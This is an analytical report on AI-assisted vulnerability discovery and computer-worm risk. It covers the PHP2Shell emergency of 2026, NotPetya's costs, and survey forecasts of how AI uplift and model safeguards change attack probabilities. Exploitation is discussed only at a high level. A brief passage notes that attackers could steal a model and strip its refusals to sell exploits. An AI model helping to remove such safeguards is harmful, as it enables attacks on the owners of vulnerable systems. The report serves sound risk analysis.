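Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and AI companies have tried to give them a head start. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* compares two such programmes. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. OpenAI gives chosen security researchers access to a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through its Daybreak initiative.

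Patch the Planet, one part of Daybreak, looks for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports on the first week. The firm's engineers worked with the volunteers and staff who maintain the software, and used AI models to find hundreds of bugs. They proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects, and were still disclosing many other bugs privately.

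Nobody knows how many of those bugs a worm could have used. Most bugs are far less useful to an attacker than an elite exploit, and attackers might never have found some of them. When maintainers fix a dangerous bug in time, they prevent the outbreak it would have allowed, so no record of worms will show the benefit.

People have to do much of the remaining work. Trail of Bits describes already overstretched maintainers who now have to separate real flaws from plausible but false reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that finding flaws does not by itself protect users, and says security engineers review the findings first to reduce the burden on maintainers.

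Each patch that defenders publish also alerts attackers to the flaw it fixes, so owners have limited time to install it before they may be attacked. A sudden increase in patches could leave organisations that are slow to install them worse off for a while, because attackers would have more known flaws to choose from. Finding flaws faster is therefore most useful for software that updates itself.

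WordPress turned on forced automatic updates for affected sites when it released the July patch, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). A forced update can reach many sites within hours, whereas a 90-minute head start protects almost nobody if half the owners take three weeks to patch. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, protected its paying customers against the attack the day the patch came out. Users of its free version were due to get the same protection 30 days later, on 16 August.

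Another approach is to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a given kind, and to have a computer check the proof. Such a proof protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet, so it doesn't depend on patching flaws before attackers exploit them.

But each proof covers only what it states. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size would not cover larger inputs or the machine's other software. A worm like Mirai could still get in through a default password that nobody has changed.

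### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The fullest test so far of AI-assisted discovery came in October 2026. PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The pair was nicknamed PHP2Shell.

AI had helped find both flaws. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Calif found the first in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI funded through Patch the Planet. Google's Wiz security team says it found the flaws independently some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI.

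News spread before the fixes were ready. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) collected reactions from the time, including rumours that working exploits had leaked. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for EU institutions, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline. Many websites shut down or went into maintenance mode in the two days before the fixes came out. Administrators shared stopgap settings, but a PHP developer warned that only updating would work.

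Some attackers knew about the flaw before the fixes were released. Amazon, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, later found that one had received an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Mass activity began shortly after the release, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

#### Many attempts, few confirmed break-ins

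The number of attempts rose quickly. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reported millions by 22 October. A laboratory in Delft, which monitors its own decoys and network telescope, had recorded just over 50,000 by 26 October. The figures probably differ because Amazon can observe far more of the internet. The laboratory's busiest hour, with more than 5,100 requests, came on the morning of 26 October.

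Attempted attacks are a poor measure of damage. On 23 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that the operators of a Mirai botnet had joined the attacks, but nobody had confirmed a successful break-in. Three days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the only confirmed successes were against decoys. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on servers he had deliberately set up to favour the attackers. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the statement because it could not confirm the link.

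The Delft data also don't fit a worm that guesses addresses. The attempts came from a little over 600 addresses in 70 countries, whereas Code Red infected 359,000 in under 14 hours. A count that small is what one would expect from many separate attackers scanning the internet with their own machines.

News of a real intrusion came on 28 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes findings by the Israeli security firm Dream that an attacker with suspected links to China had gained full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. The servers were firewalls running an old version of PHP that the four updated releases of 21 October did not cover.

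Dream infers that the attacker used AI from the presence of AI coding and hacking tools and the style of nearly 40 scripts. This is reasonable evidence that AI helped, but it can't show how much.

The intrusion was small-scale espionage. About 19,000 such firewalls were exposed to the internet worldwide, and the attacker chose 240 and took over 25. The attacker deliberately passed over many of the firewalls to focus on particular countries, so these numbers are weak evidence of how far a worm could have gone.

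#### Why no mass outbreak followed

The exploits were probably unreliable, because attacks often failed even against decoys, which researchers leave vulnerable on purpose. Modern systems place each program's data at unpredictable positions in memory, and an attack that targets the wrong position usually fails. Brumley and colleagues had recommended this kind of defence against fast worms. Researchers had shown a way around it by 23 October, but a method that works on one server may not work on another with different settings. Some owners may also have patched or disconnected their servers in time.

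PHP2Shell also does not meet Halstead and Righetti's definition of an elite exploit. It needs no action by a user and targets extremely common software, but the attacker's code runs only with PHP's permissions, not an administrator's. The attacker Dream tracked needed a second flaw, in the Linux operating system, to take full control.

At least one firm, Trail of Bits, seems to have built a reliable exploit. Its head, Dan Guido, said the exploit was "production-grade", worked against standard configurations and gave full control of the server. The firm has kept it private. If his description is accurate, skilled people had something close to an elite exploit within days of the fixes, and no outbreak followed because they did not want to start one. A criminal group with the same exploit might have acted differently, so the lack of an outbreak in October is better evidence of who had a reliable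 exploit than of how many servers were vulnerable.

#### A head start that ran out four days early

OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can find dangerous flaws before criminals do, and called the resulting lead a "Defender's Window". The dates only partly support this. Calif found the first flaw in August and the earliest known attack came on 17 October, so defenders had at least six weeks, but they had not finished patching by the time of the attack.

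The attackers of 17 October may have learned of the flaws from a leak, but they could realistically have found them on their own, because Wiz found the same flaws independently within weeks. Calif says it used only generally available models without special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. An attacker who knew PHP equally well could have done the same.

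Halstead and Righetti asked the people they surveyed about a policy of giving vetted defenders a new model four months before its developer releases it as an open-weight model. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. The first PHP flaw took seven to twelve weeks to get from discovery to a fix. At the patching paces estimated earlier, owners would need another seven to sixteen weeks to patch 80 percent of machines. On that timeline, a flaw found early in the period would take three to six and a half months to find a fix for and patch, so four months is tight unless fixes come as quickly as cPanel's or install automatically.

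In December 2026, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* asked whether the industry had overreacted to what some were calling "Black October". The attempts before the fixes and the 25 captured servers show that the danger was real. It is harder to say whether the danger justified taking so many sites offline, because nobody can observe what would have happened to them if they had stayed up.

On 23 November, a little over a month after the emergency fixes, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same line of attack.

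## Damage: what outbreaks cost and what AI might add

A worm's speed and the number of machines it infects are poor guides to its cost. Slammer spread faster than any other measured worm, but it erased nothing, and filters soon cleared most of the congestion it caused. Conficker infected between 5 and 13 million computers, but its creators never used it for a major attack. NotPetya infected perhaps 670,000, yet Halstead and Righetti put its cost at about $10 billion. It differed from the other two in its payload and in the time its victims needed to recover.

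### NotPetya, June 2017

Russia released NotPetya on 27 June 2017, during its conflict with Ukraine, to damage Ukrainian organisations. According to *Maersk NotPetya Cyberattack (2017)* (Babumba, 2026), the worm entered through a compromised update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Because companies trusted this software, the worm did not have to break through their firewalls. It then spread through each internal network, partly with EternalBlue, the leaked exploit that WannaCry had used, and partly by gaining administrator privileges. Microsoft had patched the EternalBlue flaw 15 weeks earlier, but the patch could not stop a worm that already had administrator access.

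NotPetya encrypted files and the records a computer needs to start up and find anything on its disk. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was pointless because nobody could decrypt the files.

The worm often infected nearly every computer in an organisation. Halstead and Righetti list a Ukrainian bank where it infected 90 percent of the computers, a group of Ukrainian hospitals that lost nearly all their Windows systems, and an American hospital network that lost all of its Windows systems. A Ukrainian official said the worm had wiped 10 percent of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. It also damaged Russian companies, which its makers had not foreseen.

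Network telescopes can't track a worm that moves inside company networks, so NotPetya has no growth curve like Code Red's or Slammer's. It evidently spread too fast for people to stop by hand. Staff at Ukraine's post office tried to shut down their systems once they discovered the attack, but the worm still infected 70 percent of the computers.

The best-documented recovery is that of Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company. The worm got in through a single computer in Maersk's Ukrainian operation that had M.E.Doc installed, and it came close to wiping all of the company's data. One backup of a domain controller, a server that holds a network's accounts and permissions, survived in Ghana because of a power cut shortly before the attack.

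After the NotPetya attack, Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications, according to SecurityWeek. This took ten days, during which employees handled 80 percent of the normal volume of work by hand. The attack cost the company between $250 million and $300 million. The reinstallation was unusually quick. SC Magazine's *NotPetya attack totally destroyed Maersk's computer network* quotes the chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying that such a job should take about six months.

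Maersk's loss averaged $5,100 to $6,100 per PC and server. This is well above the price of an office computer because it includes the business the company lost while its systems were down.

### What the cost estimates rest on

The $10 billion figure for NotPetya comes mainly from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only one Halstead and Righetti found that explains its method. Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses reported by eight infected firms outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared companies that did business with those firms to similar companies that didn't, and found that customers further down the supply chain lost $7.3 billion in revenue. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 prices, and four fifths of it is the supply-chain loss.

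The study may overstate the damage, since customers who could not buy from one firm may have bought from a rival or waited. It may also understate the damage, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti roughly estimate that including these omissions would raise the total to $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti's second method gives a much lower worldwide total of $2.6 billion. Ukraine's finance minister said that the attack had cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, or about $560 million, which is $1,100 for each of 500,000 infections. Halstead and Righetti then assume that the cost of an infection rises in proportion to a country's income per person, so that one in Germany costs 17 times as much as one in Ukraine. They trust this total less, with good reason, because the head of Ukraine's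 cyber police called such sums "rather arbitrary" in the same news article.

The infection count is also weak, because it comes from an anonymous security expert who based it on what he saw while helping several large Ukrainian companies. NotPetya's cost was therefore probably between about $3 billion and $17 billion, and $10 billion is a reasonable figure to remember, but only as an order of magnitude.

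WannaCry's cost is harder to estimate, and Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous attempt to do so. Their upper limit is $4 billion, from multiplying 230,000 infections by $17,000, their cost per infection for NotPetya. They treat this as an upper limit because WannaCry did less harm to each machine. Their lower figure of about $1 billion starts from an estimate that the attack cost English hospitals and specialist clinics £6 million. They have little confidence in the result because they had to scale that estimate up to the whole health service and then to the world. A government estimate for the health service was £92 million, about 15 times their £6 million starting figure.

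The cost of WannaCry could also have exceeded $4 billion. Kryptos Logic's estimates of the number of systems it disrupted before the kill switch ranged from a few hundred thousand to 2 million. At $17,000 each, 2 million machines would have cost $34 billion. That total may be wrong, but it shows how much the result depends on an uncertain count.

### Why older and larger figures are unreliable

Johansmeyer's dataset, the source of the list of 17 major worms, puts the cost of two email worms, SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), at $65 billion and $67 billion. By these figures, each of these older worms cost several times as much as NotPetya, although neither destroyed data.

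Johansmeyer warns that hardly any of these figures come with an explanation of how they were calculated. When sources disagreed, he used the highest estimate, because he wanted to show that even by high estimates cyber risk is smaller than many people argue. That choice makes a large difference. At a US House committee hearing in November 2003, estimates of SoBig's cost ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source in the dataset puts the cost of the 1999 Melissa worm at more than $1 billion, while the figure in the plea agreement of the worm's author is more than $80 million.

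Many of the largest numbers came from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its model secret and that critics accused of inflating losses to attract attention. By its figures, annual damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. Over the same period, a survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found a 1.6-fold rise in losses. Halstead and Righetti apply the survey's growth to Mi2g's 1999 figure and get $4 billion for 2003, compared with Mi2g's $120 billion. The survey is incomplete too, since companies calculate their losses in different ways, but it is probably more reliable about the trend.

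This comparison undermines one of their arguments. They accept the decline in major worms after 2004 partly because they see no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time. But if Mi2g's totals grew almost 30 times too fast, the exaggeration changed enormously in four years. In that case, some worms from 2003 and 2004 may have met the dataset's minimum of $800 million in claimed costs only because claims were so inflated by then. Counts of infected machines are better evidence of the decline because they don't depend on cost estimates.

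### Estimates of a worst case

Halstead and Righetti also estimate what worst-case versions of the two 2017 worms would have cost at the time. They use three rough extrapolations and one set of scenarios from Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

| Method | Estimated cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend WannaCry's growth by 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores saturation and defenders' response |
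| Apply Ukraine's loss of 0.5% of GDP to the whole world | $408 billion | Depends on the finance minister's figure |
| Replace 5% of the world's computers | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
| Lloyd's scenarios (2019) | $85 billion to $193 billion | Some calculations are opaque |

The replacement estimate contains an arithmetic error. Replacing five percent of 2 billion computers, or 100 million, at the stated price of $500 each would cost $50 billion, not $25 billion.

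A more serious problem with the extrapolation from WannaCry is that it assumes exponential growth continues until the worm has infected every vulnerable machine. On a logistic curve, growth slows well before that, and defenders use the extra time. The extrapolation also assumes a doubling time of 1.2 hours, three times the 24 minutes estimated earlier for an outbreak that started on a single machine. Both doubling times can be right only if the worm started on several thousand machines or slowed down a great deal as it spread.

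Damage also tends to grow more slowly than the number of infections. A company with a tenth of its machines infected may already have to stop work, so infecting the rest adds less damage. A cleaning method that works on one million machines will also work on a hundred million, so it only has to be developed once.

The Lloyd's scenarios are more detailed. In the mildest, a worm encrypts about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies and causes losses of $85 billion. Clean-up accounts for only $8 billion and ransoms for $1 billion. Lost production and consumption make up $50 billion, and the remaining $26 billion falls on other businesses. Without that $26 billion, the losses come to about $2,000 per computer, roughly a third of Maersk's loss per computer. Either Maersk's losses were unusually high, which is plausible for a company that handles so much trade, or the scenarios are too mild.

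Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 would have cost on the order of $100 billion. They doubt that a similar worm could do as much damage today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and current security software often reacts when a machine suddenly starts scanning a network. They therefore use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a present-day worm.

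### From attackers to expected losses

Risk depends on the chance of an attack as well as the damage it would do. Halstead and Righetti calculate the chance that each of the five classes of attacker will attack by multiplying its capability by its willingness. They then combine these chances into the chance of at least one attack.

Two classes with a 10 percent and an 11 percent chance of attacking, for instance, give

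$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.89) \approx 0.20.$$

The chance of an attack in a given year is slightly below 21 percent, the sum of the chances for the two classes, because both might attack in the same year. If an attack costs $10 billion, as in the study's example, the expected damage is $2 billion a year. No single year would match that figure, because on average four years in five would have no attack and the fifth would have a loss of $10 billion.

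Capability consists of writing an elite exploit and doing the rest of the work. The table gives median estimates, in percent, from the authors, experts and superforecasters, in that order. The expert medians come from only four people.

| Class of attacker | Willing | Able to write an elite exploit | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99 / 90 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Lone professional | 85 / 85 / 99 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 |
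| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4 / 60 / 90 | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 |
| State team of 100 | 4 / 57 / 18 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 |
| State team of 1,000 | 3 / 35 / 5 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 |

With these medians, the formula gives a yearly attack probability of about 4 percent for the authors, 26 percent for the superforecasters and 38 percent for the experts. The study's own results differ somewhat because it runs simulations over the full range of estimates. The historical rate is about 13 percent a year, between the authors' figure and the superforecasters', because WannaCry and NotPetya were the only two such attacks between 2009 and 2025.

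Most of this disagreement is about which attackers would be willing to release a worm. The experts' figure comes mainly from the strongest states, which they consider far more likely to do so than the authors do. The superforecasters worry more about organised groups and second-rank states such as North Korea. The authors give low figures for all of these because few such attackers have launched a destructive worm, and because a worm can also harm the country that released it. The groups also disagree internally. Some experts gave a second-rank state a 1 to 5 percent chance of writing an elite exploit, and others gave it more than 50 percent.

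The model also makes the questionable assumption that all lone attackers in a class are equally able. A capability of 0.1 percent therefore means a 0.1 percent chance that every lone professional could write an elite exploit. It could just as well mean that one in a thousand can. Respondents put the number of lone professionals at 10,000 to 100,000, so 10 to 100 of them could then write the exploit. If 8 percent of those could do the rest, about one to eight people could already build the whole worm.

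Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to give the size of each class as a separate number. No lone attacker has launched a major worm since 2004, so either the capability figures are too high under the second reading, or the few people able to launch one don't want to.

### What respondents thought AI would add

The first wave of the survey, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and eight experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters and four experts. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study.

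Respondents compared two versions of 2026. In the baseline, AI did not improve further. In the uplift scenario, AI had already enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit, which was the survey's threshold, and anyone could download the model without safeguards.

| Forecast for 2026 | Group | Baseline | With uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
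| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a very costly attack roughly triples in both groups. In the risk model, which counts only the first major attack, expected annual damage rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

The dollar totals are less reliable than the ratios. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the baseline totals implausible, because past attacks imply only about $1 billion a year. Very small probabilities explain part of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095 percent chance to losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage. Few people can reliably tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but confusing the two here changes the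 expected damage by billions of dollars. The same error would affect both scenarios, so it distorts the ratio between them less.

How much of the increase comes from exploits alone? Suppose that AI raised lone professionals' chance of writing an elite exploit to 25 percent and changed nothing else. With the authors' other figures, the chance of an attack from this class would be

$$0.25 \times 0.08 \times 0.85 \approx 1.7 \text{ percent}.$$

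That adds about $170 million a year if an attack costs $10 billion, and $1.7 billion if it costs $100 billion. Using the experts' median estimates, it adds nothing, because their median estimate of the chance that a lone professional could do the rest of the work was zero.

An increase near the top of the $1 billion to $10 billion range therefore requires AI to help with more than writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti think a model good at writing exploits would probably also be good at the other tasks, since both depend on general coding ability. Respondents added that such a model might also make organised groups and states more capable. If AI helped only with exploits, the result might look more like the months after the Shadow Brokers leak, when anyone could download EternalBlue but only states launched major worms with it.

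### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The survey also compared unrestricted open-weight release with two more cautious policies. Under the first, a company keeps the model on its own systems, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and tries to block ways around the refusals. Under the second, the public version has the same protections for four months, while four large software companies and three vetted security organisations use an unrestricted one. After that, anyone can download the unrestricted model.

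The median respondent in each group expected either policy to reduce the chance of a $10 billion attack. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect.

Respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Several feared that a sophisticated group would steal the model, remove its protections and sell exploits to everyone else, which would make the safeguards partly ineffective. Refusals also hinder defenders, because a company can't easily tell an attacker's request from a security researcher's.

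The value of early access depends on how quickly fixes reach users. At the patching rates seen after Code Red and Conficker, four months would barely be enough, but owners sometimes patch much faster now. Halstead and Righetti cite the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers, when owners patched 80 percent of servers within 10 days of the fix and more than 92 percent within 23 days. If a flaw took as long to fix as the first PHP one and owners then patched at that pace, they would be mostly done within 9 to 14 weeks of its discovery. Four months would then be enough for flaws that defenders find in the first few weeks, but not for those they find near the end of the four months. However, the Exchange owners had a strong reason to hurry, because attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

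Halstead and Righetti expect better models to raise the risk at first, because AI speeds up finding flaws, exploiting them and writing fixes, but does less to get people to install the fixes. They expect the added risk to be clearest between two weeks and three months after a model's release. After 6 to 12 months, new software that AI has checked before release starts to replace the old, and they find the net effect much harder to predict.

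In 2026 Anthropic used elements of both policies for its Mythos model. It first gave access to about 150 vetted organisations, and later publicly released Fable, a version with strong cyber safeguards.

### How the forecasts look at the end of 2026

Halstead and Righetti think the survey's median dates for the uplift threshold, 2031 and 2029, already look too late. A later chapter of their study gives the dates as 2032 and 2030, but the difference hardly matters, given how much models improved within months of the survey.

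Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. In another test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch becoming available.

These results don't settle whether AI has reached the threshold. None of the exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed met all their criteria for an elite exploit. The threshold also concerns what moderately skilled hackers can do with a model, but these tests were run by Anthropic's experts with very large computing budgets.

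No AI-enabled worm appears to have caused losses of a billion dollars or more in 2026. In mid-October, eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) still described a series of studies of what AI could do for self-spreading malware. A loss on the scale of NotPetya's would be hard to miss, but a smaller outbreak could more easily go unnoticed. The use of AI to write a worm could also go unnoticed, because finished code may not show whether a person or an AI wrote it.

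A single year without a $10 billion attack is a very weak test of the forecasts. The experts put the chance of no such attack in 2026 at 88 percent in the baseline scenario and 59 percent in the uplift scenario, so a year without one favours the baseline by only 1.5 to 1. The superforecasters put the chances at 95 and 85 percent, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. The year also matched neither scenario, because AI became much better at writing exploits while Anthropic kept Mythos behind access limits and safeguards.
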